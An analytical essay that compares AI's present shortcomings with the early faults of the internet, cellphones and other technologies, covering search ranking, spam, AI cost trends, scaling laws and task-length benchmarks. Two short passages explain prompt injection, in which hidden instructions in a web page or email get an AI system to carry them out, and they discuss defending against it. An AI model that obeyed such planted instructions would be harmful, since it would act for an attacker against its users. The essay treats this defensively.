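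Encryption protects a card number on its way to the shop, but not from a dishonest shop or a thief who copies the shop's customer records. Shoppers began paying online despite these risks, largely because American law already limited their own loss from a stolen card number to $50, and card companies often waived even that.

**Search.** Search engines in 1995 ranked pages mainly by the words on them. This worked less well as the web grew, because each query matched more pages. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the Stanford students who founded Google, reported in 1998 that only one of the four leading commercial search engines showed its own page in the top ten results when someone searched for its name.

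Brin and Page ranked pages by the links between them. A page's score is

(1 − d)/N + d × (the sum, over all pages linking to it, of each page's score divided by its number of links),

where N is the number of pages and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Suppose that page A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links only to A. Solving the three equations gives scores of 0.39 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.40 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores almost twice as high because its link comes from a page that scores well and links to nothing else.

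Stoll had said that the web lacked editors, but in a sense the millions of people who made links were its editors. Each link was a judgment that the other page was worth visiting, and the formula adds those judgments up. Growth alone could not fix poor search, because a bigger index made it worse. The fix took a new idea, which also depended on growth because a small web would have had too few links to count. Since AI developers also rely heavily on growth, this is probably the most encouraging precedent for them in the history of the internet. But link ranking only made the web easier to search. It did not make the web accurate, because a page can have thousands of links and still be wrong.

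**Speed.** This was plainly a fault of degree, yet better modems could not have removed it. In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Labs proved that a noisy line has a maximum rate:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal/noise).

A phone call uses a band of frequencies about 3,100 hertz wide. If the signal is 3,000 times as strong as the noise, the limit is 3,100 × 11.6, or about 36,000 bits a second. Modems reached 33,600 in 1996. The later 56,000-bit modems gained a little more by using the parts of the phone network that had become digital, but modems that sent data as sound over a phone line got little faster after that.

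Broadband got around the limit by using a wider band of frequencies. Digital subscriber lines (DSL) used about a million hertz above the voice range on the same copper wire, and cable modems used the lines that carried television. With the same signal-to-noise ratio, a million hertz would carry over 11 million bits a second, though real lines carried less because high frequencies fade over distance. Phone and cable companies had to install new equipment town by town, which took many years. Someone extrapolating modem speeds in 1996 would have correctly predicted that speeds would rise, but not how.

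### Spam, fraud and break-ins

In January 2004 Bill Gates told the World Economic Forum in Davos that spam would be "solved" within two years. By most counts, close to half of all email is still spam.

Gates had sensible remedies in mind. Mail systems could require an unknown sender to solve a puzzle that only a person could do, or require the sender's computer to do a calculation that took little computing for one message but a great deal for a million. His favorite was a kind of postage, which the sender would pay only if the recipient rejected the message.

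Postage looked so promising because spam earned so little per message. In 2008 Chris Kanich and colleagues, computer scientists in California, took control of part of a spam network and recorded what happened to its messages. About 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases, worth roughly $2,700. That is less than $8 per million messages, so spam was profitable only if sending a million messages cost less than that. Postage of one cent per message would have added $10,000 to the cost.

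But postage works only if nearly every mail provider in the world adopts it, and it would have penalized newsletters that readers forgot they had signed up for. Spammers also sent much of their mail from computers they had infected, so the computers' owners would have received the bill. Providers relied mostly on filters instead. Google says its filters stop more than 99.9% of spam. At that rate, someone who is sent 100 spam messages a day would see one about every ten days, and for that person Gates was nearly right. Spammers are still active, though, and the filters need constant updating.

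Metcalfe's eleven reasons included a wave of security breaches in early 1996, which he expected to drive serious users off the public network, according to Elon University. Breaches have continued, but serious users stayed. Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI. Part of the problem is the original design, which researchers made for colleagues they trusted. For example, the 1982 email rules let senders put any name in the "from" line, and not everyone uses the sender checks that were added later.

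These lasting faults all have opponents, people who work to defeat the fixes. Spammers are paid to get past filters, and they change their methods when a filter improves. Slow modems had no such opponents. This suggests sorting AI's faults by whether anyone is working against the fix. Nobody is doing so for hallucination, so developers who reduce it can expect to keep most of what they gain. Prompt injection does have opponents, because it is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI system reading it will carry them out. If the internet is any guide, companies will manage that problem for decades without ending it.

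### Covello's objection: the internet was cheap

In June 2024, Jim Covello, the head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, made a different argument against comparing AI with the internet. Allison Nathan interviewed him for the bank's report *Gen AI* (2024). He estimated that companies would spend over $1 trillion on AI infrastructure over the next several years. To earn that money back, he said, AI would have to solve very complex problems, which he didn't think it was designed to do.

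The early internet let cheap services undercut expensive ones from the start. Amazon could sell books for less than Barnes & Noble because it had no shops to maintain. AI instead replaced low-paid work with very expensive technology. Covello's team found that AI could update the historical figures in its company models faster than a person, but at six times the cost.

Covello also dismissed the usual reply that new technology starts out expensive and gets cheaper, calling it "revisionist history". Chips became cheaper, he argued, because rivals such as AMD forced Intel to keep improving, and Nvidia had no comparable rival in AI chips. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, had raised its prices over twenty years from tens of millions of dollars to, in some cases, hundreds of millions. Even if AI costs fell, they would start from a very high level.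 The late-1990s servers that people often cited cost $64,000 each, but the internet had needed far fewer of them than AI needs chips, and it had not needed a new power grid. He added that AI, unlike smartphones, had no roadmap.

This history is only partly right. Personal computers started out expensive and became cheaper, as the Altair's price per kilobyte shows. Amazon had lower costs than a bookshop, but it lost money every year until 2003, and investors covered the losses. Uber, another of his examples of a cheap service displacing a costly one, first made an annual operating profit in 2023. The internet looked cheap partly because it ran over phone lines that other people had already paid for. AI has also been cheap for most of its users, since ChatGPT has always had a free version. The main difference is how much the companies behind AI have to spend.

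### What has happened to the price of AI

Covello's forecast about costs is easier to test. Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching a given score on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, over three years. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were all recent, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, puts the fall at 5-fold to 10-fold a year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

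Even the lower range of price declines would have quickly eliminated the sixfold cost disadvantage in Covello's spreadsheet example. This would take 13 months if prices fell 5-fold a year, and 9 months if they fell 10-fold. After two and a half years, the work would cost 2% to 11% of what it costs by hand. This assumes that the cost of updating a company model follows the same trend as the benchmarks, which is plausible but not certain.

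Critics reply that newer models use far more text to do a job. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a little shorter than a word, so

cost of a task = price per token × number of tokens.

If the price per token falls 10-fold but a model uses 20 times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Many recent models are reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At and is one of the AI industry's harshest critics, cites a case in which a model used 603 tokens to produce two words. He also quotes Ewa Szyszka, who writes for a company that makes coding tools. She estimates that the cost of running AI applications rose about 10-fold in two years, because the best models cost the same per token and applications used many more tokens. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, found, however,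 that Google's list prices had roughly tripled each year and OpenAI's were rising again, while Anthropic's had stayed level or come down.

Both sides' figures are correct because, as with the cost of training, the bill for the newest models can rise while the price of a fixed task falls. Szyszka's applications kept moving to the newest models and giving them bigger tasks, whereas Epoch AI held the task constant.

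The cost of a fixed job has fallen even when extra tokens are counted. Epoch AI, as quoted on the blog Simian Words, recalculated its trends using the cost of a whole test, including tokens. The biggest change this made was to reduce one estimated fall from 400-fold a year to 200-fold. The MIT researchers also used the price of running whole benchmarks, so their figure already allows for longer answers.

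Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, has argued that reasoning models create a lasting cost burden, because the company pays for the extra thinking at every use and can't spread that cost over more customers as it can with training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that these costs can be large at first but doubts that they last, because the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. The high costs then shift to the newest and hardest tasks.

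Zitron has a better objection, which is that prices can fall without costs falling. OpenAI can cut its prices to match a competitor and take the loss. This may well explain some of the decline, and the MIT researchers list economic forces among its causes, alongside better hardware and algorithms. But subsidy is unlikely to explain most of it. Many companies rent out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a small hosting firm has little reason to sell below cost for years.

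Covello expected one company to go on dominating AI chips, and he thought this would stop the price of AI from falling. The company did stay dominant, but the price fell anyway because the companies making models competed with each other.

### Covello's revision

In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), a podcast recorded that May, Covello began with what he had got wrong in his earlier forecasts. Far more consumers had taken up AI than he expected. He had also predicted that the large cloud companies would cut their spending if their shares did badly for long enough, but they spent more even though their shares did badly. He called the technology's progress "incredible". In 2024 he had doubted that AI would ever be as important as the internet or the cellphone. By August 2026, according to Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the AI Investment Landscape* (2026), he thought it could be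 one of the most transformative technologies of our lifetime.

He had become, if anything, more skeptical about returns. Most consumers used free versions, so the money would have to come from businesses, and many of those were losing more on AI than two years earlier. Chipmakers were earning record profits while their customers lost money, a pattern he had never seen in 16 years of covering the industry. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *'At some point you've got to make money'* that OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion and that neither was profitable.

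But his explanation for the weak returns had changed. In 2024 he said that AI often failed at basic summaries and might never reason well enough to replace people. In Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026), he writes that the models' ability no longer holds businesses back. The problems he now describes are badly organized data and the use of expensive models for simple jobs. Those are faults in how companies use AI, and companies have fixed similar ones before.

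George Lee, a more optimistic colleague at Goldman, raised the possibility on the podcast that if every firm in an industry cuts its costs with AI, competition could force them all to pass the savings on to customers, leaving the firms no richer. Internet users got free maps, free email and cheap books, and many of the companies that first offered them went bankrupt. So poor returns for investors would be weak evidence that AI still doesn't work.

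### Zitron's objection: these are not early days

In August 2025, Zitron rejected the comparison with the early internet, arguing that a technology in its early days is obscure and short of money. Only about half of American adults were online in 2000. AI has had plenty of attention and money: over 10,900 news headlines about ChatGPT in its first few months, about a third of the world's venture capital in 2024, and more than $500 billion of capital spending by big technology companies in 18 months. He argues that if AI still has no product that justifies all this, the reason can't be that it is new. He also thinks the early internet's usefulness was obvious to anyone who tried it.

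Stoll had been using the internet for twenty years and disagreed. The internet of the later 1990s was also well known and well funded. Stoll called it trendy and oversold in February 1995. Netscape had never made a yearly profit when it went public that August, yet its share price doubled on the first day. In December, according to Elon University, Metcalfe joked about a search for "greater fools" to absorb the industry's losses. In 1999 alone, the shares of thirteen large companies rose by more than 1,000%, according to Goldman Sachs (2025). Zitron's description fits the internet before about 1993. By then it had been a government-funded research network for more than twenty years.

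The objection still has some merit. A fault that remains after hundreds of billions of dollars of effort is probably harder to fix than one that nobody has worked on. Thousands of well-paid people have been trying to fix hallucination since 2022, which weakens the argument that "it's early". Counting years since ChatGPT therefore makes AI look younger than it is.

Whether spending can fix a fault depends on whether the remedy is already known. Slow connections had a known remedy, so paying for more equipment fixed them. Better search needed a new idea, which came from two students while established companies with far more money were getting worse results. Spending on AI has mostly bought more chips for methods that developers already had, so it is weaker evidence that faults needing new methods will be fixed. Zitron went further and concluded that language models would soon stop improving,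 but the models released since have disproved this.

### What a crash leaves behind

Optimists sometimes say that even a crash would help AI in the long run, as the fiber-optic boom helped the internet. After Congress deregulated American telecommunications in 1996, companies spent more than $500 billion in five years on cable, switches and wireless networks, most of it borrowed. According to a 2002 article that Zitron quotes, no more than 2% of North America's new long-distance capacity was in use. Prices fell until many of the companies could not pay their debts. By October 2002, the technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index had lost nearly 80% of its value.

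The fiber-optic cables stayed in the ground, and their glass strands can last for decades. Companies had laid many more strands than they needed because most of the cost of a cable is in digging the trench. Engineers can also raise a strand's capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. New owners bought the networks for a fraction of what they had cost to build, and the cheap capacity helped make services such as YouTube and streaming films affordable a few years later.

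Chips are a much worse inheritance than fiber. Zitron points out that by 2025 a buyer could get an A100, a leading AI chip of 2020 that had cost over $10,000 new, for about $3,000 on eBay. That is close to the price we would expect from Epoch AI's figure for chips. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, it buys 3.7 times as much after five years, so a five-year-old chip is worth little more than a quarter of its original price even in perfect condition. Zitron adds that AI chips have fewer uses than fiber, and that cheap ones were already on sale but had not led to any new uses.

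He overstates that last point, since cheaper computing is one reason the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen. But a five-year delay would ruin most of the value of a data center's chips, while it did very little harm to the fiber. The buildings, cooling systems and power connections would last much longer, but they are the smaller part of the cost.

Knowledge would also outlast a crash. A trained model is a file, and copying it costs almost nothing. If every AI company failed, people could still run the open-weight models they had downloaded, and the published methods for training new ones would still work. The best closed models would be less certain to survive, because they would belong to whoever bought the bankrupt companies' assets.

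Zitron doubted that the main owners of AI chips would go bankrupt, since they are among the richest companies in the world. Covello thought in 2024 that this might make a crash milder than the one in 2000. The argument is weaker now that, according to Goldman in May 2026, the companies building AI data centers are using up their cash and borrowing more.

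## The first cellphones: two decades of improvement, and whether anyone could foresee it

Altman chose the cellphone for his comparison, and people overcame its early faults more completely than the internet's. Motorola's DynaTAC 8000X, the first handheld cellphone to go on sale, came out in 1983 at $3,995, or about $12,900 in 2025 dollars. It weighed 28 ounces (790 grams) and needed ten hours of charging for about half an hour of talk. Martin Cooper, the engineer who led work on the prototype, liked to joke that the short battery life didn't matter because nobody could hold the phone up that long. Altman's phone with a black-and-white screen must have been a later one, since the DynaTAC showed only a row of red digits.

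Calls were expensive too. In Chicago, the first American city with a commercial cellular network, customers paid $50 a month plus 40 cents a minute at busy times. At first only a few large cities had a network, and coverage within them was patchy.

These networks were analogue, so a phone sent the caller's voice as an ordinary radio signal that anyone with a radio scanner could hear. In December 1996 a Florida couple with a scanner recorded a conference call between Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and other Republican leaders, and The New York Times printed parts of it.

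Each phone also identified itself by broadcasting its phone number and serial number without encryption. A thief with a receiver beside a busy road could collect these numbers and program them into another phone. The victim then got the bill for the thief's calls. By the mid-1990s, cloned phones were costing American carriers hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### What fixed each fault

**Capacity.** The first car phone service, which opened in St. Louis in 1946, had six channels and later only three, so callers constantly got busy signals, according to American Heritage's *Cell Phone Revolution*. In 1947, engineers at Bell Labs proposed dividing a city into small cells, each with a low-power transmitter, and using the same frequencies again a few cells away. An American carrier in 1983 had about 312 voice channels, typically shared among groups of seven cells. Each cell therefore had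 about 45 channels, and a city with 10 cells could handle about 450 calls at once. Halving the radius of every cell fits four times as many cells into the same area, which raises the city's capacity to about 1,800 calls on the same frequencies.

American carriers went from a few hundred cell sites to 60,000 in about fourteen years, according to the trade paper RCR Wireless News. Smaller cells also saved battery power, because a phone can reach a nearby cell site with a weaker signal.

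**Eavesdropping.** Digital phones, which arrived in Finland in 1991 and in the United States soon afterwards, turn speech into bits and compress it. The first American digital standard fitted three calls into the space of one analogue call. Digital speech is also easy to encrypt. The early encryption was weak, and researchers publicly broke the main European cipher in 2009, but people with ordinary scanners could no longer listen in.

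Carriers stopped phone cloning by changing how the network verifies a phone's identity. The phone and the network share a secret key. The network sends a random number, the phone combines it with the key and returns the result, and the network checks the result by doing the same calculation. The key never goes over the air, and the next call uses a different random number, so a thief who records the exchange can't use it to clone the phone.

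Like spammers, phone cloners worked to defeat every fix, but they largely lost because the new design removed what they had been stealing. Some thieves now persuade a carrier's staff to move a victim's number to a new phone, which is slower. So a flaw that attackers actively exploit can nearly disappear if engineers redesign the system instead of filtering out attacks. For prompt injection, a similar redesign would mean an AI system in which text on a web page could never act as an instruction, however an attacker worded it.

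Cellphones became lighter and ran longer because better chips needed less space and power, and because lithium-ion batteries, which Sony began selling in 1991, stored far more energy for their weight than the DynaTAC's nickel-cadmium ones. Motorola's MicroTAC of 1989 weighed about 12 ounces, and its StarTAC of 1996 weighed about 3. The first iPhone weighed 4.8 ounces, and Apple promised up to eight hours of talk time.

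The price of calls fell mainly because of competition. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, at first licensed only two carriers in each city. In the mid-1990s, it began auctioning licenses to more carriers. The average monthly bill was about $97 at the end of 1987 and $39 at the end of 1998.

Some of these faults eased within five years, while others took closer to twenty:

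| Fault in 1983 | When it eased for most American users | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Most cities had no network | Late 1980s, though rural gaps remain | About 5 |
| Expensive car phones | About 1988, when some cost under $1,000 | About 5 |
| Heavy, expensive handhelds with short battery life | Mid to late 1990s | 12 to 15 |
| Expensive calls | Late 1990s | About 15 |
| Cloning | Late 1990s | About 15 |
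| Eavesdropping | About 2000, when most subscribers had digital phones | About 17 |
| Little use except for calls | 2007, with the iPhone | 24 |

Most of these faults were matters of degree. No early cellphone had a fault like hallucination, so the table is little help in estimating how long hallucination might last.

### The forecast of 900,000 subscribers

People who defend AI against skeptics often cite a forecast that the consultancy McKinsey supposedly made for AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly. In the version told by WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, McKinsey projected in 1980 that there would be 900,000 American cellphone subscribers by 2000, and concluded that the technology was not worth pursuing. The actual number was 109 million, about 120 times as many.

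The evidence that McKinsey made this forecast is thin. No copy of the study seems to have become public, and the best-known early account is in a survey of telecommunications that The Economist published in October 1999, almost twenty years after the event. In that account, the 900,000 phones were for the whole world, and McKinsey's reasons were that handsets were heavy, batteries kept running out, coverage was patchy and calls cost too much. The story has since changed further. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* turns the phones into smartphones, which did not yet exist.

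According to WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*, Craig McCaw found the 900,000 figure in 1981, in projections that AT&T had filed with the FCC. McCaw, who then ran a small cable television company, saw an opportunity and went into cellular. So AT&T probably did forecast about 900,000 American subscribers, but McKinsey may or may not have supplied the figure.

The forecast was also probably not the only reason AT&T left the cellular business, though the story is usually told that way. When a court settlement broke up the company in January 1984, its cellular licenses went to the new regional phone companies. AT&T returned to the business ten years later by buying McCaw's company for more than $11 billion.

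Other forecasters were just as far off, so the point doesn't depend on the McKinsey story. In 1980 Motorola, which was building the phone, published a forecast for ten large American markets in 2000. Time gives its total as 207,399 phones. According to RCR Wireless News, many early estimates assumed that only 1% or 2% of people would subscribe, and put the total below 1 million even in 1990. The industry actually reached 1 million subscribers in less than four years, 13 million after ten and 60 million after fifteen. Analysts in 1993 joked about the old forecasts while publishing new ones that were also far too low.

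Simple extrapolation would have overestimated growth instead. Subscribers had multiplied thirteenfold in about six years, and another five years at that rate gives about 110 million in 1998, nearly double the true figure. Tech Insider's *AT&T survey of demand for wireless communications* describes a more accurate approach, in which AT&T asked more than a thousand people about pocket-sized phones in the early 1990s. From their answers, AT&T estimated that over half of American households would want such a service once it had been widely available for ten years, which turned out to be about right.

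If The Economist was right about the forecasters' reasons, they treated four problems that could be gradually reduced as permanent, as Stoll did with the internet. That is a good precedent for the early-shortcomings argument. But people retell embarrassingly low forecasts more often than ones that were too high. For example, Motorola also backed Iridium, a satellite phone company that went bankrupt in 1999, nine months after its launch, because far fewer people signed up than it had planned for.

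### The roadmap objection

Besides his argument about cost, Covello objected to the comparison with phones because he saw no similar roadmap for AI in 2024. AIwire's *Is the GenAI Bubble Finally Popping?* quotes him as saying that AI's supporters simply trusted that uses would appear. He had been a semiconductor analyst when smartphones were new, and phone makers of that time published plans, such as building in GPS, that proved accurate. Zitron repeats the objection in Where's Your Ed At and mentions hundreds of presentations from the early 2000s.

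This objection is stronger than it may seem. A company that can say which part will fix a fault, and when that part will be ready, probably knows how to fix it, while someone who says only that the technology will get better may not.

Covello was comparing AI with the smartphone of the early 2000s, though, when cellphones had already been on sale for almost twenty years. ChatGPT was eighteen months old when he spoke, so a fairer comparison is with the phone of 1983. The question is then whether anyone in 1983 had a roadmap for how cellphones would improve.

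A good engineer in 1983 could have listed most of the technical fixes described above, though not their dates. Engineers had understood small cells for decades, phone companies had been sending speech between exchanges in digital form since 1962, and everybody in electronics expected chips to keep shrinking. Companies that wanted a cellular license had to file their planned coverage, demand surveys and expansion plans with the FCC, according to RCR Wireless News. But nobody knew how many people would want a phone, or what they would do with it besides talk.

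The later roadmaps also failed to predict how people would use the technology. GPS in phones was fairly easy to predict, partly because the FCC had ruled in 1996 that carriers must be able to locate people who called 911 from a cellphone. But knowing that phones would have GPS wasn't enough to predict that people would use it to hail rides from strangers. European carriers spent around $100 billion on licenses for faster networks in 2000 and 2001, expecting customers to pay for services such as video calls, but few did.

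So AI is like the early phone in lacking a list of future uses. The rest of the objection is about fixing faults. In 1983, engineers knew roughly how to fix the phone's faults. AI developers have nothing as specific, but they have several trends that might serve as a substitute.

### Scaling laws

The oldest of these trends concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then

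loss = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens.

A model would have a loss of 0 if it always gave the right token a probability of 1, and a loss of 0.69 if it always gave that token a probability of one half. Researchers measure loss on text that the model has not seen in training.

A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the size of a training run. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

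loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The first term is an estimate of the loss that would remain however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text should have a loss of

1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.94.

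Making both quantities ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to 1.81. This removes half of the loss that any model could remove, though the improvement looks small for so much extra computing.

Developers can use such formulas to make forecasts. OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its main model of 2023, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Phone makers in 1983 had no forecast of that quality. But doubts about scaling spread in late 2024, when larger training runs were reportedly yielding less than companies had hoped. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-4.5, which disappointed many people when it was released in February 2025, seemed to confirm those doubts.

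### OpenAI's record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since 2022, measured on its own computer code. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, matches some of these figures with what the models could do. The last column is the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token:

| Loss | What the model could do | Typical probability |
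|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Reason usefully step by step | 40% |
| 0.76 | Solve open problems in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 (not yet reached) | Unknown | About 50% |

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, analyzed the data. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February, seven times as fast. The difference matters for forecasting because going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

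Returns diminish under a scaling law, so we would expect such a speed-up only if developers suddenly used much more computing or found better methods. Pachocki credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent AI's own contribution to the work. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. thezvi considers this possible but unlikely.

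### Why falling loss does not predict uses

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out most of what Covello wanted to know. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at the next level but writes that he does not know what they will be. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

This is partly because loss is an average over tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a mathematical argument is right, and a new model raises the probability of the correct token from 10% to 90%. The new model usually succeeds where the old one usually failed, but the average loss has fallen by only ln(9)/1,000, or about 0.002. Better guesses about punctuation could lower the loss just as much without making the model more useful.

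Small improvements at each step also compound over a long task. If a job has twenty steps and the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes the whole job correctly 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. An employer might find the first model useless and the second worth paying for.

Loss also measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and whatever led to success is strengthened. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many tests. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a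 Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on Kaplan's figures.

The opposite mismatch has also occurred. The loss of OpenAI's models has recently fallen sharply, while two indexes of general capability have stayed on trend. To explain the gap, researchers at METR hypothesized in December 2026 that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

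### The length of tasks that AI completes

METR's own trend is closer to what users care about. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR timed skilled people on software tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

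*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent doubling time at about three and a half months.

Forecasts from the slower trend have been too low. Starting from GPT-4 and doubling every seven months gives a horizon of about two hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was six times that, and even the bottom of its wide uncertainty range was five hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but the horizons could be off by a factor of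 2.3 in either direction. METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also say that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the trend covers only software and that succeeding half the time is a low bar. How low depends on how quickly success falls off with length. METR fits a curve of the form

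chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s),

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and s sets the steepness. Marcus gives a horizon of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is about 4 hours. These two figures make s equal to 1. The curve then implies 95% success on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 10 minutes, though the tests were not designed to measure such high success rates.

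An optimist can use the same curve to argue that unreliability is a matter of degree. If the curve keeps its shape and horizons double every three and a half months, models would go from 50% to 99% success on 16-hour tasks in about two years. With the older doubling time, it would take almost four years.

Evidence from actual work suggests that this is too optimistic. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about AI's performance on their own employees' tasks. Models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmark trends were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR had expected some gap, because an expert who knows a company's code may work up to ten times as fast as the outsiders METR timed. That leaves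 a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. The length of these tasks at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. Four months is a short record, but it covers the work that AI companies most want their models to do.

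## Technologies whose early faults lasted

People who defend a struggling product by pointing to the early shortcomings of other technologies usually choose ones that later succeeded. They leave out failures such as the Picturephone, a video telephone that AT&T launched in 1970 and gave up on within a few years. This selection bias matters because the failures had large early faults too.

### How much early faults reveal

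Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much difference the failures make. Suppose that 20% of new technologies succeed, that 95% of the successes begin with large faults, and that 98% of the failures do. These numbers are only an illustration. Of 1,000 technologies, 200 succeed, and 190 of those began with large faults. The other 800 fail, and 784 of those began with large faults. Someone who learns that a technology began with large faults should therefore put its chance of success at

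190 / (190 + 784) = 19.5%.

The chance was 20% before, so the faults are almost no evidence in either direction.

Listing more successes would not change this much, because successes help us estimate only the 95%. To estimate the 98%, we would have to look at failures, which the usual list leaves out.

Examples like the DynaTAC are useful for answering a critic who treats AI's faults as a bad sign, which is all that the defensive version needs. Suppose the critic believes that only 60% of successful technologies began with large faults. The chance that a faulty technology succeeds would then be 120 / (120 + 784), or about 13%. The three histories are a good reason to raise the 60% to something like 95%, which brings the forecast back up to 19.5%. But even if every success in history had begun with large faults, the forecast would be only 20.3%, so the examples add almost nothing to the predictive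 version.

The predictive version needs evidence that is more common among successes than among failures, and fast improvement plausibly qualifies. If 80% of successes and 30% of failures improve quickly in their first few years, seeing quick improvement raises a 20% chance of success to 40%. Nobody knows the real percentages, but this is why recent trends in language models are better evidence about AI's future than the first cellphone is.

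*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) gives some support for the high percentages in the example. Korzekwa studied major inventions for AI Impacts, a research group, and concluded that the first version is almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message as long as a couple of tweets and failed completely after three weeks. The first nonstop flight across the ocean crash-landed in Ireland. The first equipment for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

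Early versions have faults because inventors who want to be first concentrate on the one or two things they need for the milestone and neglect everything else. For example, a team that turns a bomber into a transatlantic plane gives up whatever it can for range. Korzekwa's clearest exception is the atomic bomb, whose designers had so little uranium and plutonium, and so little time, that they solved most of the practical problems before the first test.

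All of these inventions eventually worked, though, so they are evidence only about successes. Korzekwa acknowledges that the sample is biased, and estimates a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the article's four patterns is mostly wrong. It can also be hard to say which version of a technology counts as the first. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, Thomas Newcomen built a more practical engine in 1712, and steam locomotives did not appear until the 1800s. Dating AI from ChatGPT rather than from a 1950s program would give a very different idea of how quickly its faults are going away.

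### Concorde

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed, entered service in 1976. It crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. When the airlines retired it in 2003, it still burned about as much fuel and made about as much noise as it had in 1976.

It burned about 25,600 liters of fuel an hour, or roughly 900 liters per seat between London and New York. A Boeing 747 used a similar total for the trip and carried about four times as many people. The reason is in the formula for level flight:

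fuel per mile = weight × fuel per hour per unit of thrust / (speed × lift-to-drag ratio).

The lift-to-drag ratio is the weight that a plane can hold up with each unit of thrust. Approximate figures for the two planes are:

| | Concorde | Boeing 747-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff weight per seat | 1.9 tonnes | 1.0 tonne |
| Fuel per hour per unit of thrust | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Cruising speed | 1,350 mph | 565 mph |
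| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7 | 17 |

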